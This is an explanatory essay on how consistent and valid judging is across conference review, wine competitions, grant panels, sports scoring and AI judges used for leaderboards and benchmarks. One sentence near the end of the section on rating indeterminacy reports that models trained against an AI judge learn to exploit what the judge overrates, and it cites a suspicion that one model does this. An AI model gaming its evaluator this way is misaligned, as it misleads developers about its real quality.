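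Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how often the 2014 papers had been cited. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no detectable correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, out of 1,264, the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. This partly supports the defenders, since replacing one accepted paper with another may make little difference to later influence. However, the accepted papers' scores also fell in a narrow range, which would weaken the correlation.

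### Gold medals at 13 wine competitions

Wine competitions seem less consistent than conferences. Hodgson (2009), in *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, examined more than 4,000 wines. Hodgson owns a winery, according to Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards*. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47% won at least one gold, and 84% of these gold medalists received no award in at least one other competition. The organizer of one large contest called the findings "hogwash", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*.

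A wine that enters many competitions has many chances to receive no award, so the 84% is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems. If every competition gave no award to 40% of its entries at random, a gold medalist entered in four other competitions would have a 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% chance of receiving no award in at least one of them. The number of golds each wine won is stronger evidence. These counts looked as though each competition had awarded its golds independently of the others, so a gold at one competition was almost no guide to the result at the next. The competitions may still agree about bad wines, since the judges in Hodgson's earlier experiment were more consistent about wines they disliked.

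When results are this random, entering more competitions makes a win more likely. If each competition gave gold to a random 12% of entries, a winery that entered a wine in five of them would have a 47% chance of at least one gold. The effect was milder in the NeurIPS experiment. Each committee accepted only about 23% of the duplicated papers, but 34% were accepted by at least one committee.

### Conference experiments in 2025 and 2026

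According to Huang, the two NeurIPS experiments were still the only direct measurements of this kind in October 2026. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a November proposal for redesigning conference review, also starts from them. Recent experiments have been about AI instead. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on the AAAI pilot of AI-written reviews, but the pilot didn't repeat any decisions.

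At the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, organizers randomly assigned some reviewers to a rule that banned language models and others to a rule that allowed limited help from them. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that acceptance rates under the two rules were 27.0% and 26.5%. Similar rates don't mean that the same papers would be accepted under either rule. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 also accepted similar numbers of papers, 206 and 195, but had only 99 in common.

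Huang estimated how often two committees would reach different decisions at another conference, ICLR, using the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted from 2017 to 2025. The method separates each paper's quality from reviewers' errors, then simulates two committees. It estimates that 20% to 25% of decisions would differ, with no clear trend over time. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the method underestimated disagreement in the NeurIPS experiment. It predicted 21.9% with four reviewers per paper, compared with the actual 26.6%. Allowing for randomness in the area chairs' decisions raised the prediction to 25.7%.

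### Drawing lots among close calls

Grant decisions are no more repeatable than conference paper decisions. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites a 2011 analysis of Australian grants by Graves and colleagues, who repeatedly resampled the reviewers' scores. Of the 620 funded grants, 59% would have lost their funding in some of the resamples. Only 9% of all 2,705 applications were funded in every resample.

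Some funders have responded by drawing lots. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes two designs. In the simpler one, the funder rejects every proposal below a threshold and draws the winners from all the others, so the best proposal can lose to one that barely qualified. The second design, used by the Swiss National Science Foundation, limits the draw to close calls. The foundation estimates an interval for each proposal's quality and sets a provisional funding line at the last proposal the budget would cover. It funds proposals whose intervals are entirely above the line, rejects those entirely below it and draws lots among the rest. If a funder had 20 grants to award, with 12 proposals entirely above the line and 18 overlapping it, those 18 would enter a draw for the remaining 8 grants, and each would have a 44% chance.

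A lottery doesn't make the winners more predictable, since a second draw would pick different ones. But it gives similar proposals the same chance, keeps favoritism out of the closest decisions and lets funders tell the losers honestly that luck decided. According to Wang, applicants to one New Zealand scheme that uses a lottery favored the idea by about two to one. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) lists several such schemes, including a trial for small research grants that the British Academy extended in 2025.

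A lottery should include only proposals that reviewers can't separate. Wang compared ways of accepting a few more papers from a set of 10,625 ICLR rejections, covering most years from 2017 to 2024, and measured the results by later citations. Taking the papers with the highest average scores worked better than a lottery among all the rejected papers, so the scores were still informative below the cutoff. Wang also tested a stand-in for the "golden ticket", which lets one enthusiastic reviewer overrule a panel. It did about as well as the lottery when the extra places equaled 10% of the year's acceptances. Wang's lottery included even the worst papers, so these results support a narrower lottery but don't count against lotteries in general.

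### Leaderboards as decisions

A leaderboard ranks AI models by their benchmark results, and readers often treat first place or a place in the top five as conclusive. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) used four AI judges, now a generation or more old, to rank ten models. Each judge repeated its verdicts ten times at temperature 0, on two or three benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict on about 5% of comparisons from one run to the next, but the top three and top five models in its ranking never changed.

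The other judges were less predictable. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed about 5% of its verdicts, yet its top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts, but its top five differed in at least 36% of the pairs, because two models were almost tied for fifth place. Whether the same winners are chosen again can depend more on the gap between the models at the cutoff than on how consistently the judge repeats its verdicts.

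The nearest equivalent of the NeurIPS experiment is to use a different judge, because running the same judge again is like asking the same committee twice. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 put 8 of the 45 pairs of models on Arena-Hard in opposite orders. Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in every run with Gemini, but only eight did so with every judge. *APRES* (2026), which had AI reviewers accept the top quarter of a set of papers, found that decisions differed less between models from the same family, so the second judge should come from another company.

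The ranking also depends on which questions happen to be chosen. Ayyagari resampled the questions to see how the ranking might look with a different set. With Gemini as judge, the Arena-Hard data couldn't reliably separate 6 of the 9 pairs of models ranked next to each other, and the number would have been the same for a judge with no randomness. More runs on the same questions therefore wouldn't help separate these models, but more questions would.

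### When two votes decide first place

Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the fewest votes that would have to be removed to change the leader in an older Chatbot Arena dataset. Removing two of the 57,477 votes was enough. In those votes, the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. The ranking method gives each model a score used to predict its chance of beating any other, so losing to a much weaker model lowers the score more than losing to a close rival.

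The table gives the number of verdicts they had to remove to change the leader.

| Ranking | Judges | Verdicts removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| MT-Bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Neither people nor AI judges produced consistently sturdier rankings. MT-Bench rankings were much sturdier than Chatbot Arena rankings whether people or AI did the judging, perhaps because MT-Bench's designers wrote the questions to separate strong models from weak ones. These results are worst cases, since the researchers removed the votes that would affect the ranking most. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The same search on basketball results found that removing only 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the leader. A fair conclusion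 is that the top two models on Chatbot Arena were practically tied and that presenting one of them as the winner was a mistake.

### Pass marks

A pass mark creates the same problem for a single model. Suppose a developer will release a model only if an AI judge approves at least 90% of its answers to 200 test questions. A model whose approval rate across all such questions is 91% will fail about 27% of the time, and one whose rate is 89% will pass about 37% of the time. If the developer tests the weaker model three times, with new questions each time, its chance of passing at least once rises to 75%, just as a winery gains by entering more competitions. The developer should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and count all of them. If a model scores close to the mark, the developer should use more test questions rather than run the test again.

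### Publishing intervals and ties

A leaderboard can give each model a range of ranks instead of a single position. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compare every pair of models and correct for the number of comparisons. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models clearly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number clearly worse. If two of ten models are clearly better and five are clearly worse, the model ranks from 3rd to 5th.

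The more common method, the bootstrap, recalculates the ranking on many random resamples of the data and reports how much each rank moves as an interval. Readers need these intervals most when models are closely tied. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, however, the bootstrap intervals for tied models contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the pairwise method.

Sorting models into tied groups makes a ranking easier to read, but the groups can mislead. The data may show that model A is better than model C without separating either from model B. Any boundary among the three would then split a pair that the data can't separate, and a single group would hide the difference between A and C. A publisher can avoid this by printing each model's interval and marking which other models are clearly better or worse.

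Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge, results from more than one judge, and a statement of which neighboring ranks the data can distinguish. Conferences and funders could publish similar evidence by sending a random sample of submissions to a second committee every few years and reporting how many winners changed. When two AI models are tied, a buyer can reasonably choose the cheaper or faster one.

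## Whether the scores measure quality

A wine competition could give the same wines the same medals every year and still be choosing the wrong wines. To test whether scores track quality, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judges, and no good one exists for most of what panels judge.

### Where an outside measure could come from

Figure skating defines quality partly through its rules, so when the ISU changes the value of an element, a different skater may count as better. Cameras can check whether officials correctly applied the rulebook's definition of a fully rotated jump, but they can't check a mark for composition.

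Wine quality depends on taste, so researchers have compared ratings with price. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analyzed more than 6,000 ratings from blind tastings. On average, people liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. Tasters with wine training showed no such tendency and may have liked the expensive wines slightly more. Price is a poor standard of quality because it also reflects scarcity, land costs and reputation, so the result doesn't show that tasters can't recognize good wine. It does raise the question of whose preferences should count as quality, since a gold medal could be a good guide to what experts enjoy but a poor one for shoppers. An organizer could test this by serving ordinary buyers unlabeled wines, some that won medals and some that didn't.

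The merit of a grant proposal shows in the results of the research, but usually only if the project is funded. A rejected project may never happen, or may go ahead with less money and a different plan. Conferences are easier to study because rejected papers often appear elsewhere, so Cortes and Lawrence could look up how often those papers were cited.

Researchers can also create a known difference in quality by planting errors. When the *BMJ*'s editors planted errors in a paper, reviewers missed most of them. This method gives clear results, but only for the kinds of flaw the researchers thought to plant.

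### Why agreement with other judges isn't enough

When researchers have no outside measure of quality, they often check judges against each other. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows in a small experiment that this can be misleading. GPT-2, an old and very small language model, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100. Two small models run locally, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, scored each answer three times.

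Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did for 92.3%. Their average scores correlated with each other at 0.53, but Llama's scores correlated with the people's average at only 0.28, and Qwen's at 0.34. Both judges scored too high, Llama by 23 points on average and Qwen by 10.

If the two judges had nothing in common except the quality that people saw in the answers, their scores would correlate at about

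$$0.275 \times 0.340 = 0.09$$

so most of the agreement between them must come from something else they share. Length is not the explanation, because Llama's scores rose slightly with the length of an answer and Qwen's fell slightly. A developer with only the two judges' scores would have seen two very repeatable judges in moderate agreement, and no sign of trouble.

Noise in the human scores can't explain the result either. The nine people's scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97, far higher than is usual for wine jurors or grant reviewers, perhaps because many of GPT-2's answers were clearly right or wrong. The two AI judges date from 2024 and are much weaker than current models, so their correlations with people are little evidence of how a current judge would perform. The warning about agreement still applies, since larger models also share errors.

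### The dispute over US health grants

The largest test of validity for human panels uses grants from NIH. For its main project grant, the R01, NIH converts each application's score into a percentile by ranking it against other applications to the same panel. A lower percentile is better, and NIH mostly funds applications in percentile order until the money runs out.

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, followed 137,215 R01 grants funded from 1980 to 2008. They counted the publications that acknowledged each grant within five years and the citations they had received by 2013. They left out rejected applications because funding itself helps researchers publish, so comparing funded and unfunded applicants wouldn't separate the panel's skill at predicting success from the effect of the money.

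The funded grants' percentile scores had a standard deviation of 10.2 points. The table shows how much lower a grant's output was when its score was one standard deviation worse.

| What the analysis accounted for | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6% fewer | 18.6% fewer |
| Field and year | 8.8% fewer | 19.6% fewer |
| Also the applicant's publication record | 7.4% fewer | 15.2% fewer |
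| Also career stage, past grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | 7.3% fewer | 14.8% fewer |

The last two rows matter most because a panel that ignored the proposals and rewarded famous applicants would also predict citations, since famous applicants get cited more. Accounting for the applicant's record and background removed only about a quarter of the link between scores and citations. Li and Agha conclude that reviewers learn something from a proposal that they couldn't learn from the applicant's CV. A score worse by 10.2 points was also associated with 22% fewer publications in the most cited 0.1% and 14% fewer patents that built on the research.

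Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analyzed the same data and reached a much less favorable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse and some institutes stop near the 10th percentile. Within that group, scores explained 0.78% of the variance in citations. The more productive of two grants would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

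### How far the two results conflict

Since Fang and colleagues looked only at good scores, a narrower range seems the obvious explanation for the weaker result. In fact, it explains very little of the difference. Li and Agha's grants received 291 citations on average, so 18.6% fewer is a drop of about 54. Citations varied enormously between grants, with a standard deviation of 574. A rough estimate of the correlation between scores and citations in the full sample is therefore

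$$r \approx \frac{54}{574} = 0.09$$

and its square, the share of variance explained, is about 0.9%. That is almost the same as the 0.78% that Fang and colleagues found among the better scores. The narrower range should have lowered the figure, but the relationship was also steeper there. Each percentile point was worth 9.6 citations among the better-scored grants, compared with about 5 in the whole sample.

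"About 19% fewer citations" and "less than 1% of the variance" describe nearly the same relationship. On average, a grant at the 5th percentile would receive about 96 more citations than one at the 15th, which matters to an agency that funds thousands of grants. But the score is almost no help in predicting citations for a single applicant, because other influences on citations are much larger.

Restricted range matters more for a question neither analysis could answer, which is how well the scores would predict results among all applications. The standard correction is

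$$r_{\text{all}} = \frac{u \, r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

where $u$ is the standard deviation of scores among all applications divided by that among the funded ones. Percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29, so $u$ is 29/10.2 = 2.8, and a correlation of 0.09 becomes about 0.25. This is only a rough guide. It assumes that the same straight line holds for every application, and that line would give the worst ones fewer than zero citations.

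Li and Agha's data also show why funded grants are a poor guide to rejected ones. About 1% of the funded grants had percentiles worse than 50, and in this group, worse scores were associated with more citations. NIH staff probably funded these applications out of order because they saw something promising in them. Ordinary applications with the same scores would presumably have done worse.

Fang and colleagues suggest that some of the link between scores and citations may come from changes over time. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while tighter budgets meant newer grants needed better scores. But when Li and Agha compared only grants from the same panel and year, the link was just as strong, so these changes can't be the main cause.

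The two teams largely agree about where the scores are informative. Fang and colleagues found that grants at the 2nd percentile or better received clearly more citations than the rest, but that citations differed little between the 3rd and 20th percentiles. In Li and Agha's analysis, a grant near percentile 0 produced 0.05 more publications in the top 0.1% than one at the 10th percentile, about as many such publications as an average grant produces in total. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was only 0.0004. Panels seem able to recognize a few exceptional proposals but not to rank the many good ones near the funding line. Li and Agha are therefore right that the scores contain information, but the scores help little with the decisions NIH finds hardest, as Fang and colleagues argue. Fang and colleagues propose choosing at random, or by the agency's priorities, among the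 best 20% of applications. Their results better support funding the top few outright and drawing lots only among the others.

The NeurIPS results are compatible with this pattern, even though scores there had no detectable correlation with citations among accepted papers. The top 2% of submissions in 2014 would be only about 34 papers, too few to clearly show an advantage at the very top.

Smaller grant studies have mostly found no association between panels' rankings and later publications or citations. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2018), a review of 105 papers, cites six that found no association and two that found a weak one. Some of these studies were too small to reliably detect a weak correlation. Fang and colleagues mention two studies that found no correlation, one of just over 400 grants at one NIH institute and one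 of 1,492 grants at another. If the true correlation is 0.09, a study of 400 grants would miss it more often than not, but a study of 1,492 should usually detect it. The larger study's result is therefore some evidence that the link is weaker in certain fields.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of what NIH wants. A careful study showing that a treatment doesn't work may help patients but attract few citations, and some authors may be cited partly because they are well known. Errors in the scores and in the citation counts both weaken the correlation, so the panels' judgment may be somewhat better than these figures suggest.

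### AI judges on preferences and on facts

AI judges are easier to test because some questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Norman and colleagues used both these questions and ones that do depend on opinion to study 21 AI judges from nine companies. They collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. They turned off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the same judges might do better in normal use.

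MT-Bench's labels record which answers human experts preferred, whereas the labels on JudgeBench's 350 pairs of answers show which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with one preferred answer.

| Benchmark | Raw agreement with the labels | Cohen's kappa | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79% to 85% | 0.38 to 0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 65% to 96% | 0.27 to 0.88 | 24 points |
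| RewardBench | 83% to 96% | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10 points |

The last column compares raw agreement with kappa, both on a scale of 0 to 100. Norman and colleagues found a gap between the two for every judge on every benchmark and recommend treating kappa as the main result. The treatment of ties probably widens the gap on MT-Bench, but raw agreement is still misleading there, because the worst judge's 79% and the best judge's 85% are close and both look respectable.

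Judges' results on one benchmark were a poor predictor of their results on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where it picked the correct answer only 66% of the time. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Eleven of the 21 judges shifted by at least four places between benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three. Many of these shifts mean little, because neighboring judges on MT-Bench differed by less than 0.01 in kappa on average, but Llama's drop is too large to dismiss for that reason.

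Three OpenAI models released between May 2024 and March 2026 show how much the choice of benchmark matters.

| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

A developer who tested the AI judges only on human preferences would have concluded that almost two years of progress had not improved their judging.

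### What repeatability and bias reveal about validity

Gemini 2.5 Flash, like Qwen 3 8B, repeated its verdicts consistently on MT-Bench but strongly favored one position. Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125, compared with Qwen's 0.992 and 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same company and generation as Flash, had the lowest position bias of all the judges, at 0.002. A developer therefore can't assume that a cheaper model will have as little position bias as a larger model from the same family.

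Repeatability is some evidence of accuracy, since a judge that can identify the right answer will usually give it every time. Across the 17 judges with published repeat tests, the correlation between repeatability and kappa on JudgeBench is about 0.3. It rises to 0.6 without Qwen, which was the most repeatable judge but one of the least accurate.

Low position bias doesn't guarantee accuracy either. GPT-5.4-mini had a position bias of only 0.013 but the lowest kappa on MT-Bench, while DeepSeek V3.2 had one of the highest biases, at 0.094, and the third-highest kappa. Judging each pair of answers in both orders can remove much of a position bias, but it can't correct errors caused by a judge's lack of knowledge.

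Norman and colleagues found that the judges had almost no preference for long answers. The correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for every judge, whereas studies from 2023 had found large effects. Norman and colleagues used only one set of instructions and warn against assuming that the bias is gone everywhere.

### How noisy labels hide differences between judges

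One possible reason why judges look so alike on MT-Bench is error in its labels. Suppose a judge picks the truly better answer with probability $a$, and a label is wrong with probability $e$. The judge agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the agreement is

$$a(1 - e) + (1 - a)e = e + a(1 - 2e)$$

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a judge that is right 95% of the time will agree with 77% of the labels, and one that is right 75% of the time will agree with 65%. The wrong labels shrink a 20-point difference in accuracy to a 12-point difference in agreement, and even a perfect judge would agree with only 80% of the labels.

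Noise of this kind can't fully explain the MT-Bench results. The best judge there agreed with 85% of the labels, so at most about 15% of them can be wrong in this sense. Errors at that rate would shrink the gaps between judges by no more than 30%. The gap in raw agreement between the best and worst judges on JudgeBench was 32 points, which that much noise would reduce to about 22. On MT-Bench the gap was 6 points. Most of the difference between the benchmarks must come from the task itself, because weaker models are much better at predicting which chatbot answer people will like than at checking mathematics. The calculation assumes that the judges' errors are unrelated to errors in the labels. Shared errors would raise agreement even where the labels are wrong.

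Judges are easier to test on questions with checkable answers, but they may still be unable to check those answers themselves. In Tiwari's experiment, both small models did best on factual questions, where the correlations between their scores and people's scores were 0.59 and 0.68. On writing, the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.13. In mathematics, Qwen's correlation was 0.51 and Llama's was 0.03. With only 60 answers in each category, each correlation could easily be off by 0.2, but the gap between factual questions and writing is larger than that.

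### Choosing between research proposals

A harder test of taste is whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5.

Getting usable labels was difficult. Four researchers scored each group of proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of the researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, about what chance would give. Agreement rose to 68% when only the preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion were counted. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any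 proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, and most of the other models did no better than chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. Fable 5's agreement rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort setting to 60% at the highest. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

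The models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same setup as the overall 60%, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points on average. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed a model's stated preference by as much as 25 percentage points.

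Label noise explains little of the models' poor showing. Suppose the label and a second researcher's preference are each right with the same probability, $c$, and their errors are independent. Then

$$c^2 + (1 - c)^2 = 0.77$$

which gives a $c$ of about 0.87. A perfect judge would agree with 87% of the labels, so the human figure of 77% is not a ceiling. Fable 5's 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 64%.

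The labels record opinions about proposals rather than the results of carrying them out. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had the resources to form a considered opinion. A model that disagrees with these labels could still be better at predicting which projects would succeed.

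*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured a related skill by its results. On eight open-ended AI research problems, a model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions. The score was how little computing the model needed to match the best human expert on the same problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37.

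The two benchmarks' results are compatible, because they tested different models on different tasks. In TasteVal, a model learns from each experiment before designing the next, whereas a judge in TASTE has to predict the value of work that nobody has done. Still, the difference in results is a reason not to treat low agreement with experts as proof of poor research judgment, particularly when the experts barely agreed with one another at first.

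Citations could serve as an outside measure too. *TastyBench* (2025) ranked papers by how quickly they gathered citations and asked models to predict the ranking. The models of that time did poorly. As with the NIH grants, a model that did well might only have learned which topics are fashionable.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

Recordings of the TASTE discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found the text confusing. A second reading or a clearer text can fix these errors. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems or research methods would behave, and 21% from different views about how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. Two researchers who weight those qualities differently can both be right, and collecting more labels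 won't produce a single correct answer.

Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what happens when a test of AI judges doesn't allow for more than one reasonable rating. Developers usually make each human rater choose one rating per item, then treat the most common choice as correct. Suppose ten people are asked whether a political joke is offensive, and all think either answer is reasonable. Forced to choose, six say yes and four say no. An AI judge that says no is marked wrong, although none of the ten would object to its verdict. If the judge settles such cases differently from most people, it will lose points on many of them and look worse than a judge that makes real mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues found that developers who used this method could select a judge that performed up to about 30% worse than the best available.

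One proposal is to ask raters to mark every rating they would accept, which separates items with one right answer from items with several. A developer can then count an AI judge's verdict as wrong only if raters would reject it. The method works less well when raters accept almost anything, because nearly every AI judge will pass.

Even a judge that passes a careful test can lose its validity once developers train a model to score well with it, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra does this.

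## Selecting, testing and monitoring judges

Organizers can also improve a panel by choosing better judges. They can test candidates before a competition, check judges while they work and study their records afterward. At each stage, the main difficulty is telling skill from luck, and how hard that is depends largely on how many items each judge has scored.

### Three ways to be a poor judge

Cao and Stokes (2010), in *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics*, studied judges at an American wine competition and separated three reasons why a judge might disagree with the others. Bias is a judge's general harshness or leniency, discrimination is how sharply the scores change with the quality of the wine, and variation is the random error that remains. In a simple form:

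$$\text{score} = \text{average} + \text{bias} + \text{discrimination} \times (\text{quality} - \text{average}) + \text{error}$$

Suppose three judges taste wines that deserve 80, 84 and 88 points.

| Judge | Wine worth 80 | Wine worth 84 | Wine worth 88 | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77 | 81 | 85 | Bias of −3 |
| B | 84 | 84 | 84 | No discrimination |
| C | 84 | 81 | 87 | Random error |

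All three judges are typically about 3 points off, so they look equally bad if the organizer only measures their distance from the right score. But the organizer can correct judge A by adding 3 points, and judge C's errors will partly cancel in the panel's average. Judge B's scores contain no information about the wines. With only three wines, the organizer couldn't tell these problems apart, because random error could produce any of the three patterns.

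A repeat test would not catch judge B, who gives every wine 84 and so always repeats the same score. Testers therefore need to compare a judge's scores for identical wines with their scores for different wines. UC Davis summarizes a study that did this, in which most judges were consistent because they could tell the wines apart, not because they gave them all similar scores.

### An accreditation test that allows for luck

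Some judges will pass any consistency test by luck. Hodgson and Cao (2013), in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, developed a test that gives the probability of passing by chance. The organizer first decides how many neighboring awards, on a scale from no award to gold, count as similar scores for the same wine. Few judges at a major competition passed, and many of those who failed had long careers in the wine industry. Hodgson and Cao concluded that wine competitions don't provide reliable recommendations.

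A simplified version shows how hard it is to design a fair test. Suppose judges pass a set if they give three glasses of the same wine the same award or two neighboring ones. A judge who guesses, giving no award, bronze, silver or gold with equal probability, would pass one set 22 times out of 64, or 34% of the time. Requiring judges to pass all three of three sets lowers that to 4%, but a good judge who passes 80% of sets would then pass the test only 51% of the time.

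More sets solve the problem. If the test has twelve sets and judges must succeed on at least eight, a guesser passes 2% of the time and the good judge 93%. But twelve sets require 36 glasses, most of the 45 that the OIV normally allows in a day. A judge who gives almost everything bronze or silver would also pass easily, so the test would still need to check discrimination.

### Whether a good record predicts the next one

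Testing helps organizers select judges only if those who do well this year also do well next year. Hodgson's California judges showed no such persistence, but noise in each year's test could have hidden it. Suppose judges' typical errors really differ by about 20% around Hodgson's figure of 3.6 points, with two-thirds of judges between 2.9 and 4.3. With one set of three glasses a year, two years' results would correlate at only about 0.12. With four sets a year the correlation would be 0.37, and with twelve it would be 0.65. Hodgson's result therefore makes large, lasting differences between judges unlikely but can't rule out small ones.

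A judge's consistency may also depend on the type of wine. *Evaluating the value of replicate tastings of a given wine* reports an experiment in which members of the American Association of Wine Economists tasted three glasses of one Sauvignon Blanc hidden among five others, then did the same with Pinotage, a red. For Sauvignon Blanc, tasters who were reliable on the identical glasses were mostly reliable on the other wines too. The pattern was much less clear for Pinotage.

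Organizers can get more data without serving more wine by using the judges' ordinary scores. In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) did this for 54 judges who scored 2,811 wines at a commercial competition, using the multiple correlation, which measures how well the best-fitting combination of other scores predicts a judge's own. Most judges' ratings had a strong positive correlation, but about 10% of judges gave ratings that were indistinguishable from random ones. Even random scores produce some multiple correlation, because the method searches for the best fit. A judge scoring 50 wines at random alongside three colleagues would typically reach about 0.25.

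Bodington (2023) reports in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* that the scores of most pairs of judges at the 2019 California State Fair had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The scores therefore contained information about the wines, even if individual judges often failed to repeat a score. But a judge's correlations with colleagues can't distinguish a poor judge from a good one whose colleagues are wrong.

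Organizers may also have a reason to prefer generous judges to accurate ones. Judges have told Bodington that competition officials asked them to award more gold medals, to please entrants and attract more entries. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is.

### Known answers hidden in ordinary work

Exam boards in England check examiners while they are marking, to catch problems before students receive their results. Senior examiners agree on the marks for some students' answers in advance, and software mixes these answers into each examiner's on-screen work without identifying them. If an examiner's marks are too far from the agreed ones, the board can stop that examiner, give more guidance and have the earlier work marked again.

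The check works better with more hidden answers. Suppose a careful examiner scores 5% of answers outside the permitted range and a careless one scores 25% outside it. If the board stops anyone who misses at least 2 of 10 hidden answers, it will stop 76% of careless examiners and 9% of careful ones. If it uses 20 hidden answers and stops anyone who misses at least 3, it will stop 91% of careless examiners and 8% of careful ones.

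This method compares examiners with an agreed standard rather than with one another, so it can detect an error that most of them share, but not one that the senior examiners made when they set the standard.

### Allowing for routines that are hard to mark

Judges make larger errors on some performances than on others, so a fair monitoring system has to account for the performance. Mercier and Heiniger (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, built such a system for the international gymnastics federation, using more than 118,000 marks from 21 competitions. They found that judges agreed much more about excellent routines than about weaker ones. An error of 0.3 points is therefore worse on a vault that deserves 9.6 than on a parallel bars routine that deserves 5.0.

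The system divides each error by the size of error that is normal for that apparatus and level of performance:

$$m = \frac{\text{judge's mark} - \text{control score}}{\text{normal error at that level}}$$

The control score, usually the median of all the judges' marks, stands in for the correct mark. If the normal error is 0.4 points for the parallel bars routine and 0.1 for the vault, an error of 0.3 gives $m = 0.75$ on the bars and $m = 3$ on the vault. A judge's overall marking score is the square root of the average of $m^2$. A perfect judge would score 0 and a typical one about 1.

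A companion paper with the same main title, *Judging the Judges* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018), applied the method to eight sports. In most, judges disagreed most about middling performances. A nearly perfect dive has few faults to deduct and a disastrous one is obviously bad, but a mediocre dive gives judges many small decisions to make. Gymnasts rarely get very low marks, so in gymnastics judges' errors mainly shrink as routines improve.

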